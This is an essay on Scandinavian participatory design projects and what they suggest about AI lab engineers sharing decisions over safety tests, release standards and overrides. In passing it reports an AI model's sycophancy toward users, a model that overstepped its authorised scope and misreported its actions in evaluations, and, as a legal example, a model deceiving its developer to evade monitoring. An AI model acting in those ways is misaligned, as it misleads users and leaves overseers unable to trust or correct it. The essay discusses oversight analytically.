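# Scandinavian participatory design in AI labs: can engineers co-design safety practices when management controls the work?

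## Worker participation in design and the question it raises for AI labs

In participatory design, the people who will work with a technology help design it. Researchers and trade unions in Scandinavia developed the approach in the 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into factories and offices. It was originally a way to reduce employers' power over the people who would have to use the machines. According to Bødker and Kyng's *Participatory Design that Matters* (2018), the early projects set out to help workers and their unions influence management's changes, and to strengthen the weaker side when a conflict was coming. Designers now often use the name for something milder, such as a workshop in which future users supply ideas.

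Engineers and researchers at companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar problem, though the founders of participatory design did not have them in mind. They write and run safety tests on models, and their employers decide what to do with the results. Whether they can co-design safety practices or only carry them out depends on which decisions they share in and who settles disagreements.

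The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began the first project in 1971, and Swedish and Danish researchers followed with DEMOS and DUE later in the decade. All three projects worked with local unions to study how computers were affecting their members' jobs. In the UTOPIA project, from 1981 to 1984, newspaper printers and researchers designed new technology together. Then the unions grew weaker. Bødker and Kyng write that the design techniques survived, but the field largely forgot the idea of pursuing democracy at work together with a strong partner.

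Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, repeat three reasons for involving workers that an earlier pair of researchers had listed in 1977: participation improves the knowledge that goes into a system, it gives people realistic expectations and so lowers their resistance to change, and it gives them a right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work. An employer can want better systems and less resistance for its own reasons, but it gives up some control when it grants workers a right to take part in decisions.

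### Why employers and workers are unequal in design decisions

Pelle Ehn, who worked on both DEMOS and UTOPIA, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that owners have power over how a company uses its resources, organises production, designs technology, and plans and controls work, as well as over the individual worker's choice of tools and pace.

In design work, the employer assigns tasks and so decides who has time to study a proposal or draft a different one. It also controls information. Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 gave unions a right to continuing information about production, but Ehn notes that it remained open whether this covered early plans to bring in a computer system. A union that learns of a plan late can argue only about details. Greenbaum (1991), in *A Design of Ones Own*, points out that management usually hires system developers to meet its own objectives, so a developer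 who speaks up for the users is working against the assignment. The employer can also dismiss people, so an employee who fights a project too hard may lose their livelihood, while a manager who ignores the employee risks little more than a worse system.

Good design methods do not remove management's control over the work. Ehn and his colleagues thought management and workers wanted partly different things. They rejected what they called the harmony view, that conflicts in an organisation come from misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up. They thought workers therefore needed their own knowledge and organisation as well as a seat in the design process. In this union-based form of participatory design, called the Collective Resource Approach, workers build their own knowledge and proposals before they negotiate with management.

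Greenbaum was more willing to start without unions. She was writing about the United States, where union membership had fallen below 17 percent, and she thought developers could win managers over with the practical argument that systems work better when users help design them. She also warned that participation in design may not lead to workplace democracy. Managers will accept her practical argument only as long as participation serves their own objectives, which it might not do if it leads to a safety check that delays a product.

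### Safety practices at a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI developers, or AI labs, are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build the most capable general AI models. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the online archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for, what standard a model must meet and who decides on release.

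A safety practice is a routine by which a developer finds, limits or reports the risks of its models, such as a pre-release test. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes them as concerning authorised scope and the reporting of actions taken during tasks. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist, explained both more simply, saying that the model should do only what the user has authorised and should tell the user what it actually did. A simple test of this kind would ask a model to tidy one folder on a computer, give it access to the whole disk, and compare what it touched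 with what it reported.

A release standard is the result a model must reach before the company lets customers use it. For the folder test, the standard might be that a new model oversteps no more often than the model it replaces. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not quite meet the company's safety standard.

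Under the California law, a developer must report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. One example is a model that, outside any test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use at the time. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

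### Three decisions inside every safety check

Staff can have a great deal of influence over one part of a safety practice and none over another, so it helps to separate three decisions:

- how staff carry out a safety check
- what standard the model must meet
- what follows if the model fails, including who may override the result

In spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI published an explanation a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

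Deciding how to check the model was largely a technical matter. Staff ran automated evaluations, experienced model designers talked to the model at length, and a small number of users tried it in a comparison with the existing version. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

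Only some of OpenAI's test results could stop a launch, and those mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress over time than to block a release. Under this arrangement, an engineer could have built an excellent deception test without affecting whether OpenAI released the model.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated scores looked good and the trial users liked the model, so OpenAI launched it. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the model on 28 April. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when the only evidence is a qualitative judgement. In its account, OpenAI attributes the decision to "we" and doesn't name a person or committee.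 The testers were mostly worried about tone and had not flagged sycophancy as such, so it would be unfair to say that managers overruled a clear warning. Still, the testers' judgement was one input among several, and someone else decided how much weight to give it.

The outcome was the reverse with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was kept off the market because of poor test results. Both times, the company kept the final say, meaning the authority to settle a disputed decision or override a safety finding. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the choice but objects that no private company should be making it. Fazl Barez of Oxford, in the same round of comments as Baronchelli, asked for independent oversight. Both want a check from outside the company, whereas participatory design would give some of the authority to staff. A lab could in principle have both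 outside oversight and participatory design.

Research on participatory projects supports treating these decisions separately. Bratteteig and Wagner (2014), in *Design decisions and the sharing of power in PD*, divide design into creating choices, selecting among them, making the selected choice concrete, and evaluating the result. Looking back at three of their own projects, they found that users had the best chances to take part in creating choices and evaluating results. Designers dominated the work of making choices concrete because they had the skills. Selection showed how much the users' contributions had counted. The evidence is limited to three projects, all research prototypes with little money at stake. Still, the pattern suggests examining who in an AI lab selects the standard and who selects what happens after a failure.

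### Consultation and co-decision

How much say co-designers have depends on what happens when they disagree with the company, because the word "co-designer" does not settle who chooses the design. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) calls for users of recommender systems to be full co-designers rather than mere study participants, and many people would want the same for engineers.

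In consultation, management informs staff and hears their views, then decides alone. The Swedish act of 1977 largely worked this way. It required employers to negotiate with the local union before any major change in production, but let them decide if the talks failed. In co-decision, staff or their representatives must agree before a decision can go ahead. The union at a Swedish locomotive repair shop sought this power in 1978 when it demanded that design methods have its approval.

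Two of Bratteteig and Wagner's projects show the difference between consultation and co-decision. In a hospital project called Florence, nurses and designers each listed their priorities and then negotiated what to build. The designers found the nurses' first choice technically dull but accepted their arguments for it. In Sisom, a tool to help seriously ill children report their symptoms, healthy children produced drawings, stories and ideas in workshops, and the designers later chose among them without the children present. The children were co-designers only in the sense that they were consulted. The nurses came close to co-decision, but they depended on the designers' goodwill and had no formal right to refuse.

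For an engineer in an AI lab, the two arrangements would look like this:

| Decision | Co-designer under consultation | Co-designer under co-decision |
|---|---|---|
| How staff carry out the check | Proposes and writes tests; management can drop a test or cut the time for it | Management needs staff agreement to drop or shorten a test |
| What standard the model must meet | Comments on a threshold before management sets it | A new threshold takes effect only with staff agreement |
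| What follows if the model fails | Reports the failure and recommends a delay; management can release anyway | The model stays unreleased until staff or their representatives agree |

Co-decision lets either side refuse a proposal, so its effect depends on what happens while they disagree. A deadlock over releasing a model that failed a test keeps the model unreleased, which is the cautious outcome. But when staff want a stricter standard and management does not, a deadlock leaves the old standard in place. A lab could also grant co-decision on test methods and only consult engineers on everything else, which would give them real authority over the part of the process least likely to delay a launch.

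Most participation in AI falls well short of co-decision. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of recent projects, which found that most inform or consult participants and few give them any control.

### Workers who use systems and engineers who build them

The metalworkers and printers in the Scandinavian projects used systems that other people had built. As a result, according to Ehn, skilled workers understood their craft but had little insight into what new technology could do, while designers knew the technology but had to learn the craft. Much of the early effort went into closing this gap in knowledge, because a union could hardly bargain over a system if it could not understand the system's description.

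Engineers in an AI lab train the models, write the evaluations and interpret the results, so they already hold what Bratteteig and Wagner call the "power of making". This gives them some influence that no manager has to grant. Whoever writes a test makes dozens of small choices, such as how many times to run it and what to count as a failure, and executives are unlikely to review most of them. Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that communities can take part in training the largest models at all, because of the capital and scale involved. Lab engineers do not face that barrier, since they already work where the models are trained.

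Lab engineers also combine two roles that the Scandinavian projects kept separate. In the 1970s, management paid the system developer as an expert, and workers had to live with the resulting system. The lab engineer is both the paid expert and a subordinate employee. Greenbaum's point about developers applies fully here: the company hired the engineer to meet its objectives and can assign them to other work.

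So engineers lack the final say more than they lack technical knowledge, though their knowledge has limits too. They may know little about revenue targets, customer contracts or the reasons for a release date. They also don't fully understand the models, but neither does anyone else, including executives. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced systems.

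The same reporting gives the most direct recent evidence about who has the final say. Employees who knew the unreleased models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The employees were anonymous and had chosen to talk to a reporter, and their fears about future decisions are weaker evidence than a documented case of executives overruling staff. Still, those fears fit the position of people who know a great deal about a system but expect someone else to decide what to do with it. Some employees believed the control problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, so giving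 staff a right of co-decision would require a way to settle who speaks for them.

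## How Scandinavian unions gained a say over workplace computers

In Scandinavia in the 1970s, it was fairly clear that unions spoke for the staff. Martin's *Unions, the Quality of Work, and Technological Change in Sweden* puts union membership at about 85 percent of the Swedish labour force in 1983. But the unions had little idea what to ask for when an employer bought a computer. Ehn repeats an explanation by the researcher Åke Sandberg: a pay claim is a number, based on members' own experience and settled in a short round of talks, while a computer system takes years to design and a union's aims for it are hard to put into figures.

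Employers and unions had already run joint experiments in the late 1960s with new ways of organising work, such as small groups that planned their own tasks. According to Ehn, Swedish managers mainly wanted to solve personnel problems and control wages better, while the unions wanted more influence, and local managers ended up controlling most of the experiments. The Norwegian metalworkers decided to do their research without the employers.

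### The Norwegian metalworkers' project

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union (NJMF), then the largest union in Norway, called for a research project on new technology at its 1970 annual meeting. The project started in January 1971 and ended before the summer of 1973, with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard as its leading researcher. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without employers taking part.

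Nygaard's team first planned a conventional study. Two researchers and two staff members from the national union would examine two or three computer systems for planning and controlling production. They would survey what the union wanted in areas such as working conditions, turn the answers into demands on computer systems, and find out what members needed to learn. Local unions at four workplaces would act as reference groups, commenting while the project group did the work.

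The union people involved could not apply the findings to their daily work, either in the factories or in the national office. Ehn blames the research plan, which the team had largely copied from how management consultants do research. A manager who commissions a study of planning systems knows the company's goals, and managers had been discussing for decades how to use such studies. NJMF had no settled goals for computers, so its members could not act on even an accurate report.

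The team then reversed the roles, so that the local unions would choose the topics, starting from problems at their own workplace, and the researchers would support them. At each of the four workplaces, union members formed study groups to learn about planning and data processing, investigate the problems they had picked, and press management for changes. The groups met at least twice a week for two to three hours. Between meetings, members drafted proposals, discussed ideas with workmates and took courses. They began with problems every worker recognised and looked for technical knowledge when a problem required it.

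One group evaluated the company's computer systems, including an online production system still under development. Other groups assessed how workers had taken part in planning a new plant, proposed a new layout for a main assembly line, and drafted a programme for the local union to pursue with the company.

The most tangible results were the data agreements, contracts between unions and employers about how companies would introduce computer systems. A local union signed the first one at the beginning of 1974. In April 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a central agreement, and many local ones followed. The central agreement also created the role of data shop steward, a workplace union representative who dealt with computer systems.

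Under the central agreement, management had to tell the stewards about new systems in language that non-specialists could understand, and give them access to all documentation on the hardware and software the agreement covered. It had to do this as early as possible, and always before putting its decisions into effect. This wording allowed a company to decide first and inform the stewards afterwards, as long as it had not yet installed anything. Still, a steward who had read the documentation could argue about a system in a way that few workers could have in 1970.

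### What DEMOS and DUE added

The Swedish project, DEMOS, ran from 1975 to 1979 with the support of LO, a confederation of mainly blue-collar unions. Its researchers worked with local unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The repair shop is the clearest example of what a union could gain from its own investigation.

In 1974 the Swedish State Railways told the union it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Management set up project groups, each with at least one union representative. The groups interviewed repair workers, broke their jobs into small steps, and combined these with a database of standard times from large companies. The computer would then issue instructions such as fetching two tools, going to the carriage, crawling into position and removing a pin, with a time for each step.

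After two years the union was unhappy with how little information and influence it had, so it turned to DEMOS. In March 1976 it formed its own investigation group of 14 people. At first the union only wanted the researchers to check whether the timings were right. After discussing it, the union and the researchers concluded that the timings mattered less than the risk that skilled repair work would become following a list of instructions, so they widened the investigation to include how the shop planned its production.

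The group found that workers lost a lot of time looking for tools and spare parts, a problem that a system for timing individual movements would not solve. The union's representatives had been asking management's project groups to deal with planning and materials before discussing time measurement. Ehn writes that their chances of influencing the design in this way were "more or less illusory". The consultants kept developing ISA-KLAR under cover of technical discussion, and how the shop should plan its work never reached the agenda.

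The union, backed by its national organisation, then demanded that the railway stop ISA-KLAR until the two sides had an agreement on its design and use. Management officially accepted this and appointed new planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. The repair workers did most of the design. They proposed that everyone should learn every stage of a repair and that teams should plan their own work. A technical specialist checked the proposals and made only minor changes.

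Ten years later, an evaluation that Ehn quotes credited the improvement in Örebro to the union's perspective, the collective agreement and a real dialogue with management. It also mentioned that the shop had a new managing director whose ideas about efficient organisation largely matched the union's. It is hard to know how much the union would have achieved with a different director.

DUE, the Danish project, ran from 1977 to 1980 and put more of its effort into education. Kyng (1996), in *Users and computers*, reports that 300 to 500 people a year took a one-week course on local union work with computers over 13 years. That is 3,900 to 6,500 course places, mostly for people no research project would have reached. In Örebro, a team of researchers had worked with a single union for years, which no university could have repeated at every workplace in Denmark.

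### How the parallel investigation worked

In the mid-1980s Ehn and Morten Kyng, who had worked on DUE, named this way of working the Collective Resource Approach. Kraft and Bansler (1992), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, explain why a union needed its own investigation. The employees whom management appoints to a project group often do not represent the union, and those who do are likely to become "hostages" with no real influence. They attend the meetings and hear the experts but have no proposal of their own. The union also finds it awkward to object later to a system that its own member helped to plan. It should therefore join management's group only if it also sets up its own.

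The union's group studies how people do the work now, what management's system would change and what else might be possible. It reports to the members, who discuss the findings and turn them into demands. The union then negotiates with management, and its representatives on the official project group can argue for a position the members already back. In the DEMOS version, the two sides could openly want different systems, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig describe it as more or less institutionalizing the conflict between workers and employers.

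All this took a lot of time. If a group of 14, like the one in Örebro, had met as often as the Norwegian groups did, the meetings alone would have taken 56 to 84 working hours a week, or roughly one and a half to two full-time jobs. The union also needed outside experts, either researchers or officials who had dealt with new technology elsewhere. In the model, national unions paid for training and research and negotiated framework agreements that local unions could build on. The Örebro union wanted the employer to pay too, and in 1978 it demanded resources for a parallel investigation and asked the railway to include them in the cost of any new system.

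Much of the research money came from governments, and the unions' political influence helped secure it. Bansler and Kraft (1994), in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order*, quote 1985 interviews about this. Kyng recalled that Denmark's Council of Technology did not want to fund a project with labor, but gave way after the Danish union confederation unofficially warned it that refusing would lead to a change in its membership. In Norway, Nygaard said, the research council learned that many members of parliament would want to hear its reasons if it turned NJMF down.

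In return, the union got a counter-proposal to put to management, such as the repair workers' plan in Örebro. With a workable alternative, a union is harder to describe as an opponent of progress, and management has to explain why it prefers its own plan.

The model failed when a union could not keep up the work or started too late. Sandberg admitted that a local union could seldom match management's knowledge or plans in quantity and quality. The Danish researchers Clausen and Langaa Jensen, whom Kraft and Bansler cite, found that the effort often rested on one or two enthusiasts and had little long-term effect. Local unions also struggled to find a clear moment to make their demands, because a company rarely decides on a system all at once. It chooses a supplier, sets a budget and runs a trial, often before asking the union for its view.

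According to Martin, even a union that joined the planning early could choose only among the machines on sale, whose designers had already decided much of how people would work with them. By the late 1970s the Swedish unions had concluded that they also needed influence over research and development.

### What employers had to do

Before the reforms of the 1970s, Swedish employers treated the organisation of work as their decision alone. Paragraph 32 of the constitution of SAF, the private employers' confederation, required every collective agreement to preserve management's right to allocate work and to hire and dismiss freely. The unions could not bargain this clause away, and after a wave of wildcat strikes in the winter of 1969–70 they saw that they were losing authority among their own members. They turned to parliament, which passed the Joint Regulation Act, often called the Codetermination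 Act in English, in 1976. It took effect in January 1977.

Besides requiring employers to negotiate before major changes (section 11), the Act let unions open negotiations themselves on any production issue (section 12). Sections 18 and 19 entitled unions to see the documents that management relied on in negotiations, and their right to continuing information covered production, personnel policy and the company's finances.

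Section 32, which the drafters numbered to echo the employers' paragraph, let unions negotiate agreements about how management ran the workplace. In any dispute over such an agreement, the union's interpretation applied until the two sides settled the matter in talks. The union could use this to postpone a decision, which was the closest the Act came to letting it block one. But the union had this power only after the employer signed an agreement. The public sector got a central agreement in 1978, while private employers resisted signing one until 1982.

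Olof Palme, then prime minister, called the Act the greatest reform in Swedish society since universal suffrage. Ehn writes that its practical effect was far less dramatic and that many union members were disappointed.

In Norway, section 12 of the Work Environment Act of 1977 covered the systems that companies used to plan and carry out work. Employers had to keep workers and their representatives informed about these systems and any planned changes to them. The section also called for workers to take part in designing the systems and to get enough training to use them. It did not let workers refuse a system because they disliked its design, but another part of the Act allowed them to halt work that endangered their health.

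A duty to inform, a duty to negotiate and a veto all involve staff, but they give staff different amounts of power. Suppose an AI lab wants to cut testing of a new model from three weeks to one. If it only has a duty to inform, it tells the staff and goes ahead. If it has to negotiate, it must first meet their representatives and hear their case, which takes time and may embarrass it into a compromise, but it can still make the cut if the talks fail. If the staff have a veto, testing stays at three weeks until they agree to a change.

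The Nordic rules on new technology mostly required no more than negotiation, and some required less. According to Kraft and Bansler, the Danish Agreement of Collaboration required employers only to notify employees of changes and hear their responses. Danish unions could not strike over a new system, since strikes were illegal while a collective agreement was in force. If talks in the joint committee went badly, either side could ask for outside mediation.

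### Kraft and Bansler's criticism and Kyng's reply

Philip Kraft, an American sociologist, and Jørgen Bansler, a Danish computer scientist, concluded in 1992 that the Collective Resource Approach had not greatly changed day-to-day practice in Scandinavian workplaces. One practical reason they gave was that unions had too little time and knowledge, and another was that management brought them in after making the important decisions. At Aftonbladet, the Swedish newspaper that tried out the UTOPIA system, management bought the technology but refused the new work organisation that was supposed to come with it.

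The unions themselves were another reason. Most Scandinavian union officials and members believed in cooperating with employers, and the national federations had built their influence on working closely with them. A local union that hired its own experts and challenged management's plans put that relationship at risk. Ehn said in a 1985 interview that LO had been lukewarm about UTOPIA, probably because it had changed its policy by the end of DEMOS and had begun to criticise the researchers.

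Kraft and Bansler also thought the other weaknesses were worse because workers could not block a system. Workers could voice their doubts in joint committees, but management could then carry on.

Their evidence came from reviews and case studies by other Danish researchers and from their own long study of how Danish companies introduced technology. It is stronger for Denmark than for Sweden or Norway, and it doesn't systematically compare workplaces that used the approach with workplaces that didn't. But people inside the tradition had come to similar conclusions. Ehn writes that the early projects had less impact than the researchers expected, because they had underestimated the constraints of power and resources. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who had worked on the Florence hospital project, also judged that user participation had done little for democracy in working life.

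Kyng replied in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994) that Kraft and Bansler had misrepresented the researchers and presented their own opinions as findings. He argued that nobody could fairly call him and Ehn naive, because they had written in 1987 that a local union could not really compete with management's resources. He also argued that the approach had moved on since the 1970s. This account of his points comes from Bansler and Kraft's rejoinder, which is hardly neutral. They responded that Kyng and Ehn had introduced the 1987 warning by calling the strategy "workable and most useful". They admitted one mistake, which was writing that unions and employers' organisations had paid for the early projects, when governments had.

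Kyng made a fuller case in his 1996 overview. Around 1970, he points out, the unions regarded technology as a technical matter with one best solution and left it to management. Twenty years later they treated it as something on which workers and employers might disagree, as they might on wages or safety. They had technology agreements, courses, and a tested method that a local union could use without a research team. Kyng calls this normalisation. It is a reasonable answer to the charge that nothing much had changed, because a union that handles new computer systems as routine business will not produce dramatic case studies.

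Kyng also acknowledged that the plan to give workers a wider choice by designing alternative systems, as in UTOPIA, "basically failed in the implementation phase", and that the national support it needed never appeared. He added that conditions for the early methods had worsened in Scandinavia since the late 1980s and had hardly existed elsewhere. He could name only one large new project of the old kind, which an Australian public-sector union had set up with the national tax office. Bødker, in *Creating conditions for participation*, accepted that corporations were very different by the 1990s, but thought designers could still learn a lot from the early projects about creating the conditions for participation.

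The two sides agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Kyng pointed to new agreements, trained people and changed attitudes, while Kraft and Bansler asked whether workers now had more control over their jobs. Both could be right, because several thousand people can take a course without changing what their employers decide. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that would settle the question, such as a count of how often management changed a system after a union made a proposal.

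Kyng disagreed more sharply with Bansler and Kraft about design methods. By the early 1990s he was working mainly on techniques that help users and designers cooperate, which he thought could give workers more leverage where general conditions already supported their influence. Bansler and Kraft accepted that the techniques could produce better systems and more interesting work. But they denied that this amounted to workplace democracy, because management still decided the pace of work and whether there would be any work at all.

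In 1991 Kyng and Greenbaum wrote that the time was ripe for combining Scandinavian methods with American projects. They thought strong unions were only a partial blessing, since unions can become resistant to change, and they saw an opportunity in American companies' enthusiasm for teamwork. Kraft and Bansler saw little chance of combining the two. Few American workers belonged to unions, and among programmers and systems analysts in private companies the share was below 0.5 percent. Surveys found that most American workers were hostile to unions. The law covered little beyond minimum wages, health and safety, and pensions. Kraft and Bansler argued that without unions, the customers for participatory design would be employers, who would adopt only the techniques that raised output.

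Bansler and Kraft also recount an exchange at a conference in Vienna. A speaker described how employees at a high-tech firm in California used the company's electronic bulletin board to criticise its personnel policies until managers shut the board down. When the Europeans in the audience asked where the union and the works council had been, the Americans replied, "What unions?"

### Which of these conditions AI lab staff have

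A union of AI engineers could draw technical expertise from its own members. Martin notes that only unions of technical workers can do this, but that members of Sweden's union confederation for graduate professionals mostly applied their expertise to questions that companies and universities had set. Similarly, a lab engineer may know how to test a model for deception but never have worked out with colleagues what result should stop a release.

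| Condition | Scandinavian unions in the 1970s | Staff of a US or UK AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Scarce; members built it up through study groups and courses | Plentiful |
| An independent body that speaks for staff | Strong unions at most workplaces | Mostly missing, though Google DeepMind staff in the UK have campaigned for a union |
| Time and money for their own investigation | Some, from unions and governments | No regular source apart from the employer |
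| Outside experts | University researchers who openly sided with the unions | Available, but the company controls access to unreleased models |
| Right to information about new systems | Yes, by law or agreement | No general right in the US; limited in the UK |
| Employer's duty to negotiate | Yes in Sweden, on major changes | Only with a recognised union, and mainly over pay and working conditions |
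| National agreements on technology | Yes | None |
| Veto over management's decision | No general veto | No |

The British right to information comes from regulations of 2004. In companies with at least 50 employees, staff can ask for an arrangement under which the employer informs and consults them, provided enough of them make the request. The default terms include consultation on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised, but management still decides. Staff can also read the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, but no earlier than the public can, and the company does not have to negotiate the contents with them.

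Engineers could form a study group like the Norwegian ones without any change in the law. They could examine how their company sets its release standards and write an alternative. They would have to do it in their own time, though, and would probably need the company's permission to show an outside expert test results from an unreleased model. Management would have no obligation to meet them when they finished.

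## Design workshops and the UTOPIA newspaper project

Because the choice of machines on sale was limited, researchers who had worked with Scandinavian unions proposed in 1980 that the unions develop their own technology. Lundin (2011) quotes their research programme in *Designing Democracy*.

UTOPIA is a Swedish acronym for training, technology and products from a skilled worker's point of view. The project began in 1981 and ended between 1984 and 1986, depending on the account. The field got most of its design methods from UTOPIA, but the project also showed that those methods can do little once a design leaves the workshop.

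### Who took part in UTOPIA

The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started the project. Its affiliated unions represented about 120,000 printers, typographers, lithographers and other skilled workers in five countries. These workers had good reason to worry about computers. Andersen explains in *UTOPIA and the Metainterface* that an assistant editor used to sketch each newspaper page, and graphic workers then fixed the exact position of the text and pictures. With the new equipment, the editor could do both jobs. By 1985 Rupert Murdoch had built a plant in Britain that could print newspapers without skilled workers.

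About fifteen people worked on UTOPIA. *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, reports that five were union members, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus. The rest were computer scientists and social researchers from the Swedish Center for Working Life, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and Aarhus University. A reference group of union representatives from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden followed the work.

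Most of UTOPIA's money came from two Swedish state bodies, the Center for Working Life and the National Board for Technical Development. A tax on all employers' wage bills paid for the Center, so employers helped fund researchers who openly sided with the unions. The commercial partners were also unusually sympathetic. The state owned Liber, the computer supplier. Aftonbladet, the main newspaper involved, was Social Democratic, and the Danish newspaper Information was owned by its staff. Lundin thinks the project would probably not have happened without this network of public agencies.

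### What each method let workers contribute

At first the researchers interviewed the graphic workers and wrote descriptions of the information a new system would have to handle. Ehn, who led the project, writes that this was not very successful. To explain why, he borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: someone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can say it, but someone who knows how a clarinet sounds will struggle to describe it. In an interview, a typographer could name the tools for making up a page and list the steps: pick up the body text with a knife, place it at the bottom of its area, adjust it to the line, then get the headline. But typographers could only show how they handled the knife, and they needed examples of good and bad pages to explain what made a layout work.

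The group therefore spent much more time on what it called mutual learning. Graphic workers and researchers together visited research laboratories, suppliers, trade shows and newspapers with different generations of equipment, and talked to other users. The graphic workers learned what computers could and could not do, and the researchers learned the craft. When an interviewer asks people what they want from a new system, their answers depend on the systems they have seen, so a typographer who has visited a research laboratory can ask for something that no newspaper owns yet.

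From 1982 the group also built mock-ups, which were nonworking models of equipment. In a "technology laboratory" at the Center for Working Life, they made computer mice out of wood and menus out of paper, and used slide projectors in place of screens. The best-known mock-up was an empty cardboard box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. Such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used with lead type, so they could imagine working with a laser printer.

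At a mock-up workstation, a typographer could act out making up a page and notice problems, such as the need for a screen big enough to show a full two-page spread. The designers could answer that high-resolution screens larger than 22 inches were very expensive. The typographer could also demonstrate what cropping a picture meant. The typographers were judging the system while doing their own job on it, and both sides learned what a requested feature would cost before anyone had spent much money.

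For longer tasks, the group made sequences of pictures, which they showed as slides or pasted on the wall. Each picture showed the next step in a job such as cropping an image. In an interview, a worker has to recall the steps, usually alone. With the whole sequence on a wall, several people can point out where a step is missing or where two of them do the job differently.

The group also had a box of waxed cards for modelling how people divided up the work. Participants could rearrange the cards to try out another division of labour and see whose tasks it affected. The cards let a graphic worker propose changes to a whole newsroom, whereas people in an interview mostly describe their own job. Of all the methods, this one came closest to questions of power, because participants could easily rearrange tasks on the cards that would be hard to move from one occupation to another in a real workplace.

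Two other methods, future workshops and prototypes, played a larger part in the AT project, described below. A future workshop is a structured brainstorm in which participants criticise their present situation, imagine what they would like without worrying about obstacles, and then work out how much of it they could achieve. They can raise complaints that their colleagues may share and turn them into proposals. A prototype is an early version of a program that partly works. UTOPIA had a graphic workstation for showing prototypes. Unlike a cardboard screen, a prototype can be slow or lose a file, so workers can comment on how a system behaves as well as how it looks.

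Ehn admits that most users found design work boring and sometimes stopped taking part because of it. He cites the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who thought participation succeeds only if it makes a difference to the participants, someone is likely to carry out the results, and it is fun. Cardboard mock-ups and games can make design more fun, but the other two conditions depend on whoever controls the budget.

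### What happened to the system at Aftonbladet

Liber was already developing a product called TIPS (Text and Image Processing System), and the UTOPIA group wrote requirements for it. In 1983 the group published requirement specifications to advise workers on what to ask for when an employer brought in new technology or reorganised the work. Unions used them in collective bargaining and local negotiations, so part of the design work directly supported the older strategy of negotiating with management.

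Aftonbladet then installed the image-processing part of the system as a pilot, and the researchers studied how staff used it in real production. Several other newspapers also tested TIPS. But Liber ran short of capital before it had finished developing the product, and sold the rights to a company that was mainly interested in image processing. Bødker and Kyng write that local unions therefore continued to have very little choice.

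Ehn says the model was sound and blames the failures on the limited money and technical expertise available in small countries. Those limits explain why other newspapers could not buy a finished system designed with graphic workers, but not what happened at Aftonbladet. According to Kraft and Bansler, management there bought the technology but refused the new way of organising work. Aftonbladet's political sympathies were as close to the unions' as any employer's were likely to be. The workshop participants could design a better division of labour, but they had no power to make the newspaper adopt it.

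The graphic workers also had a conflict with the journalists. If editors could place text and pictures on a screen, the two occupations had to settle who would make up the page. The project's newsletter illustrated this in 1985 as a "battle over the midfield". UTOPIA's designs were meant to harm neither group. But Ehn thought the plan might fail more because the unions didn't cooperate than because of the newspaper owners or suppliers. The researchers later said this lack of cooperation had ended their hopes for a new Scandinavian model of developing technology. The graphic workers' union had started the project and supplied its worker members, so it is not surprising that the journalists saw less in it for themselves.

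Göransdotter (2024) makes a related criticism, arguing that the union effectively shut unskilled workers out of the trade by designing tools for experts. The union feared that employers wanted layout tools almost anyone could use, which would have lowered the value of its members' skills and their pay. Unskilled workers who might have wanted jobs in the trade were not represented in the laboratory.

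UTOPIA did spread a great deal of knowledge. About 50,000 graphic workers received the 48-page final issue of its newsletter, and Bødker, Ehn and colleagues believe that union members came to understand the new technology at least as well as their employers did. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in Britain and the United States. The project may have helped, but Swedish unions were also much stronger and had legal backing, so the comparison is weak evidence of the design work's effect.

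### Managers and staff together in the AT project

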